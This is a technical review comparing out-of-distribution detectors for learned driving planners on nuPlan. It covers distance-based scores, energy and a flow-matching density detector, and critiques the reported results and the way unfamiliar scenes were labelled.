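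Because each Gaussian has its own S_c, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre is no longer enough. The logarithm of one Gaussian's density is

−½ d² − ½ log det S_c + constant,

and the middle term, which measures how much space the Gaussian covers, differs between Gaussians. In two dimensions, a Gaussian with standard deviations of 0.5 has 16 times the density at its centre of one with standard deviations of 2. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, therefore use the full log-likelihood whenever the covariances differ. They also warn that a covariance matrix has no inverse if it comes from fewer samples than the features have dimensions. With 300,000 scenes and six Gaussians the average is comfortable, but a Gaussian that settles on a hundred unusual scenes in a 128-dimensional space would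 fail.

A mixture of two Gaussians solves the two-cluster example. The point (0, 0) lies six standard deviations from each cluster centre, so its log density is about 17 lower than at either centre.

A mixture with only one Gaussian ranks scenes exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. In Wang and colleagues' results for PlanTF, the lGMM and Mahalanobis detectors have the same FPR95 and AUROC to two decimal places in open loop but differ in closed loop. A one-Gaussian mixture could not explain the closed-loop difference, so one of the open-loop entries may be a copying error.

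### The mixture's first test on traffic

Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) applied the mixture to driving in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*. Their network forecast where other road users would go over the next five seconds. Its encoder produced a vector of 128 numbers for each road user, based on the traffic and lanes within 50 metres. After training the network, they froze it and fitted two modules to these vectors, the mixture and a small network that learned to predict the size of the forecast's error.

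The data came from Shifts, a public collection of recorded drives. The 388,406 training sequences were all from Moscow in dry weather. Of the 36,804 test sequences, 9,939 were unfamiliar because they were recorded in rain, in snow or in other cities such as Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor.

| Score | AUROC for unfamiliar scenes (higher is better) | Area under the error curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
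| Latent Gaussian mixture | 56.8% | 0.440 |
| Error-predicting network | 52.3% | 0.232 |
| Random order | 50% | 0.536 |
| Perfect order | 100% | 0.190 |

The right-hand column measures how well a score picks out bad forecasts. It gives the area under a curve of average error. Each point on the curve is the average over the scenes that remain as the scenes with the worst scores are discarded step by step.

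Wiederer and colleagues concluded that the two tasks need separate modules, the mixture for novelty and the trained network for error. The evidence is much stronger for error than for novelty. Only the error network learned from examples of bad forecasts, including those in familiar scenes. The mixture detected novelty better than the other methods tested, but its result of 56.8% is not far above chance. The network's inputs were tracks and maps, so snow could affect the features only by changing how people drove.

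Wiederer and colleagues also used unfamiliar scenes to tune the detector. They chose six Gaussians from eight options, ranging from 1 to 16, based on AUROC on a development set that included 9,569 unfamiliar sequences. The detector took 0.05 milliseconds per inference on a desktop processor.

Retraining the forecasting network with a fixed spread around each predicted path raised the mixture's AUROC to 59.3%. This 2.5-point gain is about as large as the mixture's original lead over the next-best method (54.6%).

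### Layer and pooling

Distance scores require a choice of which layer's vectors to use, and results on images conflict. Lee and colleagues found that distances in earlier layers often separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than distances in the final layer. In *ReAct*, Sun and colleagues found that early layers responded similarly to the two kinds of image, and that capping activations worked best in the second-to-last layer. The two studies used different networks, images and scores, so neither establishes which layer is best for a planner.

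A planner's structure helps in choosing which vectors to compare. An exceptionally long vehicle could stand out in the vectors before the Transformer layers. A car driving the wrong way is unusual only in relation to its lane, and its vector reflects that relation only after those layers.

How a scene's vectors are pooled into one matters just as much. Lee and colleagues averaged each image feature over all positions. In a traffic scene with 50 vectors, averaging reduces the effect of one strange vector to a fiftieth. Taking the maximum of each number across the vectors preserves large values but misses unusually small ones. Using only the car's own vector avoids pooling, but that vector may hold little about objects that don't affect the plan. Wiederer and colleagues scored each road user separately, which leaves open how to combine those scores into one score for the scene.

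Using fewer dimensions saves memory and makes the inverse of S more stable. If a direction has a variance of 0.0001, a deviation of 0.1 counts as ten standard deviations, and a small error in the estimated variance changes the score a lot. But the directions in which familiar scenes hardly vary may be the ones that distinguish unfamiliar scenes. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the full vectors of 2,048 numbers worked better than a learned 128-number summary on every set of unfamiliar images. The ViM detector, which combines the logits with the part of the vector outside the main directions of variation, averaged an AUROC of 85.93% in Kim and Yoon's ImageNet comparison, against 80.24% for Mahalanobis.

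### Recent corrections to the Mahalanobis distance

Dividing vectors by their length also improves the Mahalanobis score. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) showed that the ordinary score depends strongly on vector length, so it rates unfamiliar images with short vectors as familiar. Normalising the features before computing the means and S largely removes this dependence and makes their distribution closer to Gaussian. In Kim and Yoon's tests, normalisation raised the average AUROC from 66.85% to 82.75% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.24% to 87.75% on ImageNet, where kNN reached 83.36%. Müller and Hein report that their version beat kNN in every case they considered, but in Kim and Yoon's CIFAR-10 tests kNN scored slightly higher, at 91.81% against 90.80%.

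Normalising can help a single Gaussian too. In the two-cluster example, a scene at (0, 0.1) is near the middle of the gap, but its raw distance is only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After normalisation, the clusters lie around (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with a standard deviation of about 0.17 along the second axis. The scene moves to (0, 1), at a distance of about 6. However, the direction of a very short vector may be mostly noise.

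Other corrections require classes. *MahaVar* adds the variance of an image's distances to all the class means, because familiar images tend to lie close to one mean and far from the rest. This raised the ImageNet average to 88.64%. With one Gaussian there is only one distance, so the variance is always zero. A builder could treat the components of a mixture as classes, but Kim and Yoon tested MahaVar only on image classifiers.

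Wang and colleagues don't report which layer they used for their Mahalanobis, kNN and lGMM detectors, how they pooled the features, or whether they normalised them. They also don't give k for kNN or the number of Gaussians for lGMM, so their planner comparison is hard to reproduce.

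## Which score does best when all are run on the same planners?

Wang and colleagues ran seven ready-made scores on four planners, in what still appears to be the only such comparison for motion planning. On average, the three distance scores separated familiar from unfamiliar scenes better than the four scores based on trajectory probabilities. But the best score differed between planners, and at the usual threshold even the best ones missed most unfamiliar scenes. The team's own detector did clearly better than all seven.

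### The planners and the test scenes

Besides PlanTF and PLUTO, the comparison covers GameFormer and PlanScope. GameFormer treats traffic as a game in which the car's plan and other road users' movements respond to each other. PlanScope uses a map of distances to the nearest obstacle to add training penalties for trajectories that come too close to something or leave the road. Jie Cheng, the first author of PlanTF and PLUTO, also co-wrote PlanScope, so three of the four planners come from closely related work. GameFormer's results differ most from the rest.

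Wang and colleagues trained each planner with its original settings but on a narrower range of scenarios. Cheng and colleagues had trained PlanTF on up to a million frames from every scenario type in nuPlan, while Wang and colleagues trained their version on 300,000 scenarios, all from the more common half of the types. The planners in this comparison are therefore probably somewhat weaker than the published ones.

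The 19,685 test scenarios include 500 of each type, or all of them where a type has fewer. The more common half has at most 37 types and so at most 18,500 test scenarios, which leaves at least about 1,200 unfamiliar ones. Rarer types have fewer scenarios, so the unfamiliar ones are probably a minority, but the team doesn't give the exact split. The cap also gives an everyday type the same weight as a much less common one if both reach 500, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar test scenarios may accept a different share of familiar scenarios on the road.

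Wang and colleagues tested each detector in open loop and in both non-reactive and reactive closed loop. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), who made the simulator, explain in *Towards learning-based planning* that only vehicles respond to the car in the reactive mode. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recorded movements, because their behaviour is hard to model. A scenario keeps its familiar or unfamiliar label even if the car's plans take it somewhere the recorded car never went. A closed-loop run contains many planning steps, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they combine these into one score per scenario.

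### The averages

The table gives the averages over the four planners, in per cent. The last row is the team's own detector.

| Score | Open loop: AUROC | Open loop: FPR95 | Non-reactive: AUROC | Non-reactive: FPR95 | Reactive: AUROC | Reactive: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.99 | 85.91 | 65.85 | 87.00 | 61.23 | 88.29 |
| Maximum logit | 68.73 | 77.93 | 68.81 | 78.49 | 66.74 | 80.11 |
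| Entropy | 59.79 | 85.38 | 58.91 | 86.35 | 58.15 | 86.39 |
| Energy | 70.54 | 73.53 | 68.47 | 77.41 | 65.26 | 79.93 |
| Mahalanobis | 73.38 | 78.73 | 74.68 | 73.50 | 73.63 | 74.65 |
| kNN | 75.71 | 76.87 | 75.05 | 76.80 | 75.66 | 74.35 |
| lGMM | 73.98 | 80.13 | 75.53 | 75.51 | 75.68 | 75.85 |
| REDOUBT | 85.16 | 55.08 | 83.00 | 59.67 | 82.05 | 61.48 |

Every distance score has a higher AUROC than every probability-based score in all three modes, and entropy has the lowest AUROC in each. Energy and maximum logit both average 68.09% across the modes, so the smoothing that distinguishes energy from a plain maximum did not improve the average.

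Choosing among the distance scores is harder because kNN leads in open loop, lGMM leads in the non-reactive mode, and the two are 0.02 points apart in the reactive mode.

In open loop, FPR95 gives a different ranking. Energy has the lowest FPR95 of the seven scores, 73.53% against 76.87% for kNN, so at that threshold it flags about 26% of the unfamiliar scenes and kNN about 23%. But kNN's AUROC is five points higher, so it ranks the scenes better overall. A builder who wants few false alarms on recorded drives would therefore pick energy, while someone sorting those recordings by novelty to choose new training data would pick kNN.

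Energy loses this advantage in closed loop, where its FPR95 is worse than all three distance scores'. Its AUROC also falls by five points from open loop to the reactive mode and the MSP's by nearly seven, while kNN's hardly changes and lGMM's rises slightly. A planner in a real car always works in closed loop, so these results count in favour of the distance scores.

None of the seven is a good detector by the standards of image classification. At a false alarm rate of 5% on familiar scenes, energy in open loop catches roughly 25% of unfamiliar scenes, and the team's own detector catches 45%.

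### The order on each planner

The open-loop AUROC for each planner shows how much the averages hide.

| Score | PlanTF | PLUTO | GameFormer | PlanScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.29 | 74.15 | 62.13 | 71.37 |
| Maximum logit | 75.14 | 74.06 | 54.08 | 71.65 |
| Entropy | 58.77 | 62.64 | 50.89 | 66.87 |
| Energy | 75.93 | 76.50 | 55.56 | 74.17 |
| Mahalanobis | 65.81 | 80.55 | 70.43 | 76.74 |
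| kNN | 66.87 | 79.03 | 80.24 | 76.70 |
| lGMM | 65.81 | 79.51 | 70.72 | 79.87 |
| REDOUBT | 84.48 | 85.50 | 84.82 | 85.83 |

On PlanTF, energy is nine points ahead of kNN. On GameFormer it is 25 points behind and not much better than guessing.

kNN has a better open-loop average than energy only when GameFormer is included. Over the other three planners, energy averages 75.53% and kNN 74.20%. In closed loop, kNN leads energy even without GameFormer, by half a point in the non-reactive mode and six points in the reactive mode.

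Four planners in three modes give twelve cases. Among the ready-made scores, Mahalanobis and kNN each have the highest AUROC in four cases, and energy and lGMM in two each. The best score depends more on the planner than on the mode. In all three modes, Mahalanobis is best on PLUTO and kNN is best on GameFormer. This is probably because of how each planner arranges its features and logits, which the next section discusses.

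The two measures can also conflict badly on a single planner. On PlanTF in open loop, Mahalanobis has an AUROC of 65.81%, which suggests a weak but usable detector, but its FPR95 is 94.54%. At the FPR95 threshold, it flags 5.5% of unfamiliar scenes and 5% of familiar ones, so an alarm is almost no evidence that a scene is unfamiliar.

A builder with a new planner and no unfamiliar scenes to test on can't know in advance which score will suit it, so the worst case matters more than the average. The lowest AUROC in the twelve cases is 66.05% for kNN, 65.45% for Mahalanobis and 52.72% for energy. On this evidence kNN is the safest ready-made choice, but its lead is too small to rule out the other two distance scores.

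### A detector based on flow matching

The team's own detector uses flow matching, a technique from generative modelling, to estimate how densely the training scenes fill the region around a new scene's features. Flow matching learns a flow that gradually transforms a simple distribution into the distribution of the training features, and it can learn a density of almost any shape. The latent Gaussian mixture also estimates this density, but has to build it from a few bell-shaped pieces.

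Training repeats one short exercise. The program takes the features z₁ of a training scene, draws a random vector z₀ from the simple distribution, and picks a random time t between 0 and 1. It then finds the point a fraction t of the way along the straight line from z₀ to z₁:

z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·z₁

A network u receives only this point and t, and predicts the velocity of travel along the line. The right answer is z₁ − z₀, so the loss is

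loss = ‖u(z_t, t) − (z₁ − z₀)‖².

Many such lines pass close to any given point, and the network learns their average velocity there. Points drawn from the simple distribution that follow these velocities from t = 0 to t = 1 end up distributed like the training features. The time t is internal to the flow and is unrelated to driving time.

To score a new scene, the detector starts at its features z₁ and follows the velocities backwards, in small steps, to a point z₀. The log density of the scene is then

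log p(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ div u(z_t, t) dt.

Here p₀ is the density of the simple distribution. The divergence, div u, measures how fast the flow pushes neighbouring points apart. The minus sign is there because the density falls where points spread out.

Suppose each scene has a single feature, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 across scenes, and the simple distribution is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The flow then doubles every number, and the integral equals log 2 = 0.693. A scene at 3 maps back to 1.5, where the log density is −2.044, so its score is −2.044 − 0.693 = −2.737. A scene at 0 stays at 0 and scores −0.919 − 0.693 = −1.612, which makes it more familiar. These scores equal the log densities of a Gaussian with standard deviation 2, so the flow has no advantage over fitting that Gaussian directly. A flow can help when the training features form curved or irregular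 clouds that a few Gaussians fit poorly.

Wang and colleagues use a mixture of equally weighted, round Gaussians as the simple distribution, so that the flow starts with several clusters. They then combine the density with the energy score from the candidate trajectories:

score = λ·log p(z₁) + (1 − λ)·energy score

Both terms are first brought to a similar scale. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and values between 0.5 and 0.8 worked best in the team's tests.

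Work on images gives some independent support for measuring density in feature space. Density models have often performed poorly on raw pixels. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested whether the use of pixels was the cause, and found that exact likelihoods computed on latent features matched the best detectors. It also describes Mahalanobis, kNN and energy as approximations of density, since all of them measure how isolated a point is. On that view, the flow detector directly computes what the ready-made scores approximate. But density depends on the space in which it is measured, and a transformation that stretches some regions of the feature space more than others can change which scenes look rare. A density model that works well on one planner's features may therefore not work well on another's.

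### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues removed the parts of their detector one at a time. The table gives the average AUROC over the four planners and, for comparison, the best ready-made score in each mode.

| Version | Open loop | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 85.16 | 83.00 | 82.05 |
| Without the energy score | 83.23 | 78.47 | 80.82 |
| Without the special encoding of t | 82.88 | 82.15 | 80.87 |
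| With a single plain Gaussian as the start | 84.42 | 82.79 | 75.46 |
| Best ready-made score | 75.71 (kNN) | 75.53 (lGMM) | 75.68 (lGMM) |

The flow's density alone, without energy, has a better average than every ready-made score, by 7.5 points in open loop and by 3 to 5 points in closed loop. Comparing density alone is fairer because the full detector uses both the features and the logits, while each ready-made score uses only one of them. The comparison doesn't include a simple mix of kNN and energy, which would be a natural competitor.

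Adding energy to the flow raises the average AUROC by 1.9 points in open loop and by 4.5 points in the non-reactive mode. About two thirds of the non-reactive gain comes from PlanTF, where the flow alone scored 69.10%, energy alone scored 70.19%, and the two combined scored 81.41%.

A jump that large is suspicious. If two scores each reach about 70%, are normally distributed and make independent errors, the best combination of them reaches about 77%. To reach 81%, their errors would often have to go in opposite directions. The flow alone scored 82.19% and 80.43% on PlanTF in the other two modes, so the 69.10% may come from a failed run or an error in the table. Without PlanTF, the gain from energy in the non-reactive mode is 1.9 points, the same as in open loop.

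Adding the energy score helps little on GameFormer (between 0.3 and 1.2 points), as expected, because energy performs close to chance on that planner. On PlanScope in the reactive mode, adding it made detection slightly worse, raising the FPR95 from 55.38% to 58.12%.

The encoding turns the single number t into a set of waves of different frequencies, which helps the network behave differently at different stages of the flow. It helps on average, but GameFormer's FPR95 in the reactive mode was about ten points lower, and therefore better, without it (56.85% against 66.83%).

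The choice of starting distribution has the most uneven effect. With a single Gaussian, the open-loop and non-reactive averages barely change, and PLUTO does slightly better. But in the reactive mode, the AUROC falls by eight to ten points on PlanTF, PLUTO and PlanScope, and the average drops to the level of kNN and lGMM. So the detector's lead in the reactive mode, the most realistic of the three, depends on this choice, and the paper doesn't explain why the other two modes are hardly affected.

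The detector takes close to 11 milliseconds per scene on GameFormer and 3.1 to 3.3 milliseconds on the other three planners. The team ran its experiments on a server with eight graphics cards, and a car's computer may be slower.

### Logits or probabilities in the energy term

The published formula for the mix uses probabilities in its energy term, but the team probably meant logits. The energy baseline's results suggest this. On PlanTF in open loop, it scored 75.93%, close to maximum logit (75.14%) and far from MSP (64.29%) and entropy (58.77%), which are computed from probabilities. It is less certain that the mix also uses logits. With six candidates, probabilities would keep the energy term between 1.96 and 2.04, but rescaling could widen that range enough for the term to count as much as the density. Anyone who wants to reuse the detector should first check the energy term in the team's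 released code.

### How exact are the numbers?

The tables give one number per case, without error bars. (In the checklist that NeurIPS requires, Wang and colleagues answer yes to the question about error bars and point to the tests of individual parts, but those are single numbers too.)

For an AUROC of 75% and between 1,200 and 9,800 unfamiliar scenes, a standard formula gives a 95% margin of error from the choice of test scenes of about 0.7 to 1.2 points either way. The formula assumes that the scenes are independent, but scenes recorded on the same drive often resemble each other, so the true margin is probably wider. The 25-point gap between kNN and energy on GameFormer is far larger than this margin, and so is the flow detector's lead on most planners. Differences of a point or less, such as those between kNN and lGMM in closed loop, are not evidence that one score is better.

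Random variation in training adds to this, and the formula leaves it out. A second copy of PlanTF, trained from different random starting weights, would have different features and logits, but all the PlanTF results appear to come from one training run. With only four planners, one unusual run could change the averages.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) shows how large such effects can be. It tested whether a network's internal features help to predict errors in the lane maps the network draws. On 4,439 frames, adding the features changed the AUROC by −1.35 points, with a 95% interval from −3.47 to +0.80. When the training was repeated with five random seeds, the average change was +0.61 points. The task differs from novelty detection on nuPlan, and the test set is smaller. Still, an effect of one or two points changed sign with retraining,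 so the smaller gains in the tests of individual parts may also be unreliable.

Some entries are also probably wrong. Besides the matching Mahalanobis and lGMM results on PlanTF, two more pairs are identical in both FPR95 and AUROC. Entropy on PLUTO has an FPR95 of 75.17% and an AUROC of 62.79% in both closed-loop modes, although other vehicles behave differently between them. On GameFormer, maximum logit in open loop and energy in the reactive mode both have an FPR95 of 93.84% and an AUROC of 54.08%. This second match is hard to explain except as an error, because both the score and the mode differ.

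These slips don't undermine the main findings, but they can affect close rankings. Correcting one planner's AUROC by five points would move an average by 1.25 points, more than the open-loop gap between lGMM and Mahalanobis.

### Were the ready-made scores at their best?

The team that ran the seven baselines was also proposing an eighth detector of its own. This is normal in machine learning and no sign of bad faith, but the new method usually gets more attention. The team tested its detector with and without each of its parts, reporting the same averages as in the main comparison and mentioning no separate scenes for tuning. The value of λ may therefore suit the test scenes a little too well.

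The paper reports no comparable search for the baselines. Normalising the features and choosing a suitable k made a large difference to kNN on images, so better tuning might close part of the gap on nuPlan.

The size of the flow detector's lead varies by planner. On GameFormer, it beats kNN by only 2.6 to 4.6 points of AUROC, and kNN has a slightly better FPR95 in the non-reactive mode (65.80% against 66.35%), which is the one exception to the claim that the flow detector wins everywhere. On PlanTF, its lead over the best ready-made score is 8.6 to 11.2 points, so tuning would have to improve the ready-made scores much more there to change the result.

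### Rare scenario types as a stand-in for unfamiliar scenes

These numbers measure how well a score separates common scenario types from rare ones. How well they also measure unfamiliarity depends on how nuPlan's labels were produced.

Karnchanachari and colleagues wrote database queries that search for low-level attributes, such as a vehicle's speed or the moment when it occupies two lanes at once. They checked 100 examples of each type by hand and refined or dropped queries that returned too many false matches, but they cared much less about finding every instance. If a query missed a scene of a rare type, that scene can end up in the familiar set under another label, and the planner may have trained on scenes of a type that the test counts as new.

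Wang and colleagues, for example, treat driving through a pick-up and drop-off area without stopping as an unfamiliar situation. But most of nuPlan's routes in Las Vegas start and end in such areas, and the cars visited them more often than other places. The planners' training data probably included many of the same kerbs and crowds under more common labels, so only the manoeuvre would have been new.

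The opposite problem is that an ordinary scene can have a rare label. *RuleFuser* (2024), which blends a learned planner with a rule-based one in unfamiliar surroundings, treats scenes from a different city as unfamiliar. It notes that driving straight along a lane is much the same in Boston and Singapore, so a learned planner can still drive well in many of those scenes. The same must be true of some of nuPlan's rare scenario types.

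Such scenes limit the score any detector can reach. Suppose 30% of the unfamiliar scenes are indistinguishable from familiar ones. A perfect detector would rank the other 70% correctly and guess on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85%. The flow detector's open-loop average is 85.16%. Nobody has measured the real share of indistinguishable scenes, so the detector could be nearly perfect and held back by poor labels, or it could be missing many scenes that are correctly labelled as unfamiliar.

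The split might also be too easy. If speed helps to define a scenario type, and the planner receives the car's speed as an input, a detector can partly separate the types by speed alone. Advani and colleagues recommend comparing every monitor of internal features with a strong baseline that combines the other information available, such as the car's state and the planned trajectory. In their study of a driving model, the driving command alone (such as "turn left") predicted one type of planning error with an AUROC of 79.5%, mostly because that error was common in turns. Wang and colleagues didn't include such a baseline. On nuPlan, one that combined the car's speed and steering, the number of road users nearby and the planned trajectory would show how much the planner's features add.

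The lGMM's results suggest that the definition of "unfamiliar" matters more than the choice among distance scores. The lGMM reached 74% to 76% on nuPlan's rare types, but only 56.8% when Wiederer and colleagues tested it on new cities and bad weather. That gap is about 17 points, while the three distance scores' averages on nuPlan differ by at most 2.4 points within a mode. The different definitions may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests also used different networks, and one scored single road users while the other scored whole scenes.

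nuPlan's rare types also leave out the larger changes that a car may meet. The recordings exclude night and heavy rain, because those would have degraded the automatic labels. Training and test scenes can come from the same streets, though not from the same day in the same city. A move to new cities is a much bigger change. In Canevaro and colleagues' benchmark, Diffusion Planner fell from 89.87 on Val14 to 37.49 in the new cities when other road users replayed their recorded movements. None of the seven scores has results there, and the four planners in the comparison don't include one that generates its trajectories by diffusion.

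### Replications

No one seems to have repeated the comparison on nuPlan since it was published in December 2025. The nearest later work, a September 2026 audit by Advani and colleagues, cites *REDOUBT* but addresses a different question. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to two sets of features inside VAD, a model that plans from camera images, and used the resulting novelty scores to predict bad plans. The scores did about as well as guessing, with AUROCs of 50.0% and 52.6%.

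The audit neither confirms nor refutes the ranking on nuPlan, because it tested only whether novelty correlated with errors on ordinary validation data, not whether the mixtures could recognise unfamiliar scenes. Wang and colleagues use a separate module to predict collisions and departures from the road, so they don't rely on novelty alone for that either.

Repeating the nuPlan comparison would not take much compute by current standards. The dataset, the simulator and the team's code are public, and six of the seven ready-made scores need at most a pass over the training features and a few lines of arithmetic. The seventh, the lGMM, needs a standard fitting routine. Most of the compute would go into training several copies of each planner, which is also the only way to find out how much the scores' ranking depends on the particular copy.

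## Why do the scores miss unfamiliar scenes, and why does their order change between planners?

Image classifiers have the same two problems. No score is best everywhere, and all of them do worse when the unfamiliar images resemble the training images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 detection methods under one protocol, splitting the unfamiliar images into "near" sets, which are hard to tell from the familiar ones, and easier "far" sets. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, next to Wang and colleagues' open-loop averages for planners.

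| Score | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | Four planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 76.02 | 85.23 | 67.99 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 76.46 | 89.57 | 68.73 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 75.89 | 89.47 | 70.54 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 55.44 | 74.25 | 73.38 |
| kNN | 90.64 | 71.10 | 90.18 | 75.71 |

The planner results are comparable to those on other hard tests. kNN and Mahalanobis do better on planners than on ImageNet's near sets, while the three probability-based scores do five to eight points worse. The FPR95 values are also similar. On CIFAR-100, Kim and Yoon measured 78% to 80% for the MSP, energy and kNN, and 91% for Mahalanobis. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. Its lowest FPR95 across 21 detectors and eight classifiers was 64.4%, compared with 62.66% for the best ready-made score on a planner. nuPlan's rare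 scenario types share most of their contents with the common ones, so much of the difficulty may have little to do with planning.

The order of the scores is harder to explain. Mahalanobis is barely better than guessing on ImageNet's near sets, yet on planners its average is higher than that of every probability-based score. Vector length may be part of the reason. *CORE* (2026) attributes the weakness of Mahalanobis on images to covariance estimates that become unreliable in high dimensions, and the ImageNet network in the table produces 2,048 numbers per image, far more than a typical planner's scene vector contains. According to the same paper, kNN has a different weakness in high dimensions, where a few stored vectors become the nearest neighbours of many others, which can make unfamiliar inputs seem close to familiar ones.

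### One scene, many good plans

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a scene allows many good plans, which makes it hard to define meaningful distances or confidence margins. None of their experiments tests this explanation.

Research on classifiers supports part of the argument. Late in training, a classifier's features often undergo neural collapse. The features of each class's images gather around one point, and these points spread out evenly. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured the degree of collapse in several networks. Scores that compare an image with class centres or neighbours did best on clearly unfamiliar images when the collapse was strong and there were many classes. Training a planner by imitation has no comparable tendency to gather its scenes into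 tight clusters.

The argument only partly explains the results for the probability-based scores. A free choice between routes, as at the two-route junction, lowers the MSP but not the energy score, so energy should do better than the MSP. It does on PlanTF, by 12 points, but on GameFormer it is seven points worse.

The argument also can't explain why the order changes between planners, because all four faced the same scenes, with the same choices. At most, the number of good plans explains a weakness that all four share. A simple check would be to compare detection in scenes where the car has one lane to follow and scenes where it has several, but no one seems to have published this.

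### What the features leave out

Imitation learning trains an encoder to keep whatever helps predict the human driver's path, and the car's own motion predicts much of that path. A car already braking for a red light, for example, will probably keep braking. On nuScenes, an older collection of recorded drives, the planner AD-MLP got competitive planning scores without any camera, using only the car's own state, its past path and a navigation command. A later planner, Ego-MLP, did so without the past path.

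*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested DrivoR, a planner that drives from camera images, by replacing the images of the current scene with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot. These features describe the road but not the present traffic. All versions also received the car's own state. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Other input to DrivoR | NAVSIM | RealEngine, closed loop | RealEngine, extra road users inserted |
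|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 93.7 | 88.2 | 53.8 |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 72.3 | 28.1 |
| None | 72.9 | 55.1 | 39.2 |

NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan's recordings, scores one four-second plan per scene. DrivoR lost less than three points on it when the traffic was hidden. In RealEngine's closed loop it lost 16 points, because after the first step the car's state reflects the planner's own driving and no longer contains clues about what the human driver did. With extra road users in the scene, using the memories was worse than using none. RealEngine's tests are small (14 ordinary scenes and 21 with inserted road users), so the direction of these results matters more than the exact figures.

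The experiment shows only what information a planner can do without, so DrivoR may still use the traffic when it has cameras. But if a planner can imitate human drivers well for four seconds without seeing other vehicles, training does little to make its features record an unusual vehicle. If an encoder gives an ordinary scene and a strange scene the same features, all logits and distances computed from those features are also the same, so no score can separate the scenes.

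Pooling can hide a strange object even when its own vector is clearly abnormal. In a hypothetical scene, a detector averages 50 object vectors, one of which is five standard deviations from normal in some direction. That vector moves the average by 5/50 = 0.1 standard deviations. If the vectors are independent, the average already varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 1/√50 ≈ 0.14 in the same units, so the strange object shifts the average by only 0.7 of its own standard deviation.

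The encoders have probably lost less information about nuPlan's rare scenario types than the distance scores suggest. The flow-matching density, which uses only the features, reached an open-loop AUROC of 82% to 85% on every planner, while kNN ranged from 67% on PlanTF to 80% on GameFormer. PlanTF's features therefore seem to hold nearly as much information about them as the other planners' features do, but kNN fails to use it. These results don't test whether the features capture a strange object in an otherwise common scenario.

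Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, found a similar gap in image features. A linear classifier trained on samples from one unfamiliar dataset detected the rest of that dataset with an average AUROC of 98.91% on ImageNet networks. When they trained it on other unfamiliar datasets instead, it reached 91.65%. A distance-based score that used no unfamiliar data reached 89.13%. The features therefore contained information about what was unusual in each dataset, but the relevant directions differed between datasets, and a general score can't be tuned to the right one in advance. The same linear test on a planner's features, with labelled unfamiliar scenes, would show whether the encoder had discarded the information or the score had failed to use it.

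### Do the features record the place?

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They made a new split in which training and test areas barely overlap, and trained each planner once on the old split and once on the new one. They then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The three planners that use sensor data scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the new split. Ego-MLP, which cannot recognise places, scored 1.5 points lower.

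The loss was concentrated at places the old training drives had passed. For the DiffusionDrive planner, it was 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere. The versions trained on the old split also predicted road hidden from every camera almost as accurately as visible road.

Löwens and colleagues had earlier concluded the opposite. They removed every Pittsburgh scene from DrivoR's training data, and its score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When Poh and colleagues repeated this with the planners DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, both planners' Pittsburgh scores fell by about 11 points.

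The two experiments used different planners and different tests. Löwens and colleagues' score includes artificial views from positions off the recorded path, where a remembered route may help less, while Poh and colleagues used only recorded scenes. DrivoR itself lost 3.4 points under the new split, though with only one training run per split. Memorised places are now the better-supported explanation for recorded scenes, but the question is still open for artificial views.

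nuPlan's planners receive a map, so they have no need to remember a road's layout. The shape of the lanes could still identify the place, and if their features encode it, a distance score would make two kinds of error. It would miss a strange event on a well-known street, because earlier scenes from that street lie close by. It would also raise false alarms during ordinary driving in a new city.

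Such a score could even do well on nuPlan for the wrong reason, if a rare scenario type occurs mainly at places that few training scenes cover. Poh and colleagues' method would reveal this without retraining, by comparing the AUROC for test scenes with and without a training drive nearby.

### PLUTO's contrastive loss

Distance scores work much better on PLUTO than on PlanTF, with Mahalanobis's open-loop AUROC 15 points higher. This may be because PLUTO, unlike PlanTF, is trained with a contrastive loss, which Wang and colleagues describe as using altered copies of scenes to shape the features. Such a loss typically pulls a scene's features towards those of a copy that should be treated alike and pushes them away from those of scenes that should be treated differently. Familiar scenes might then form tighter groups with emptier space between them, which would help a distance score.

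*Open Horizons* (2025) offers some support from images. On two ordinary classifiers, kNN and Mahalanobis did poorly and energy had the highest AUROC, at 64.64% and 70.64%. On CLIP, a network trained with a contrastive loss to match images with their captions, a distance score reached 87.95%, just ahead of energy at 87.46%. The paper suggests that CLIP's features are compact and well clustered. But CLIP also learned from far more images than the two classifiers, and this may matter more than the loss.

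Other image results are mixed. CIDER trains a network to draw each class together and push the classes apart, then uses nearest-neighbour distance. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on images far from the training data, it scored higher than kNN with ordinary features on CIFAR-10 (94.71% against 92.96%) but lower on CIFAR-100 (80.49% against 82.40%).

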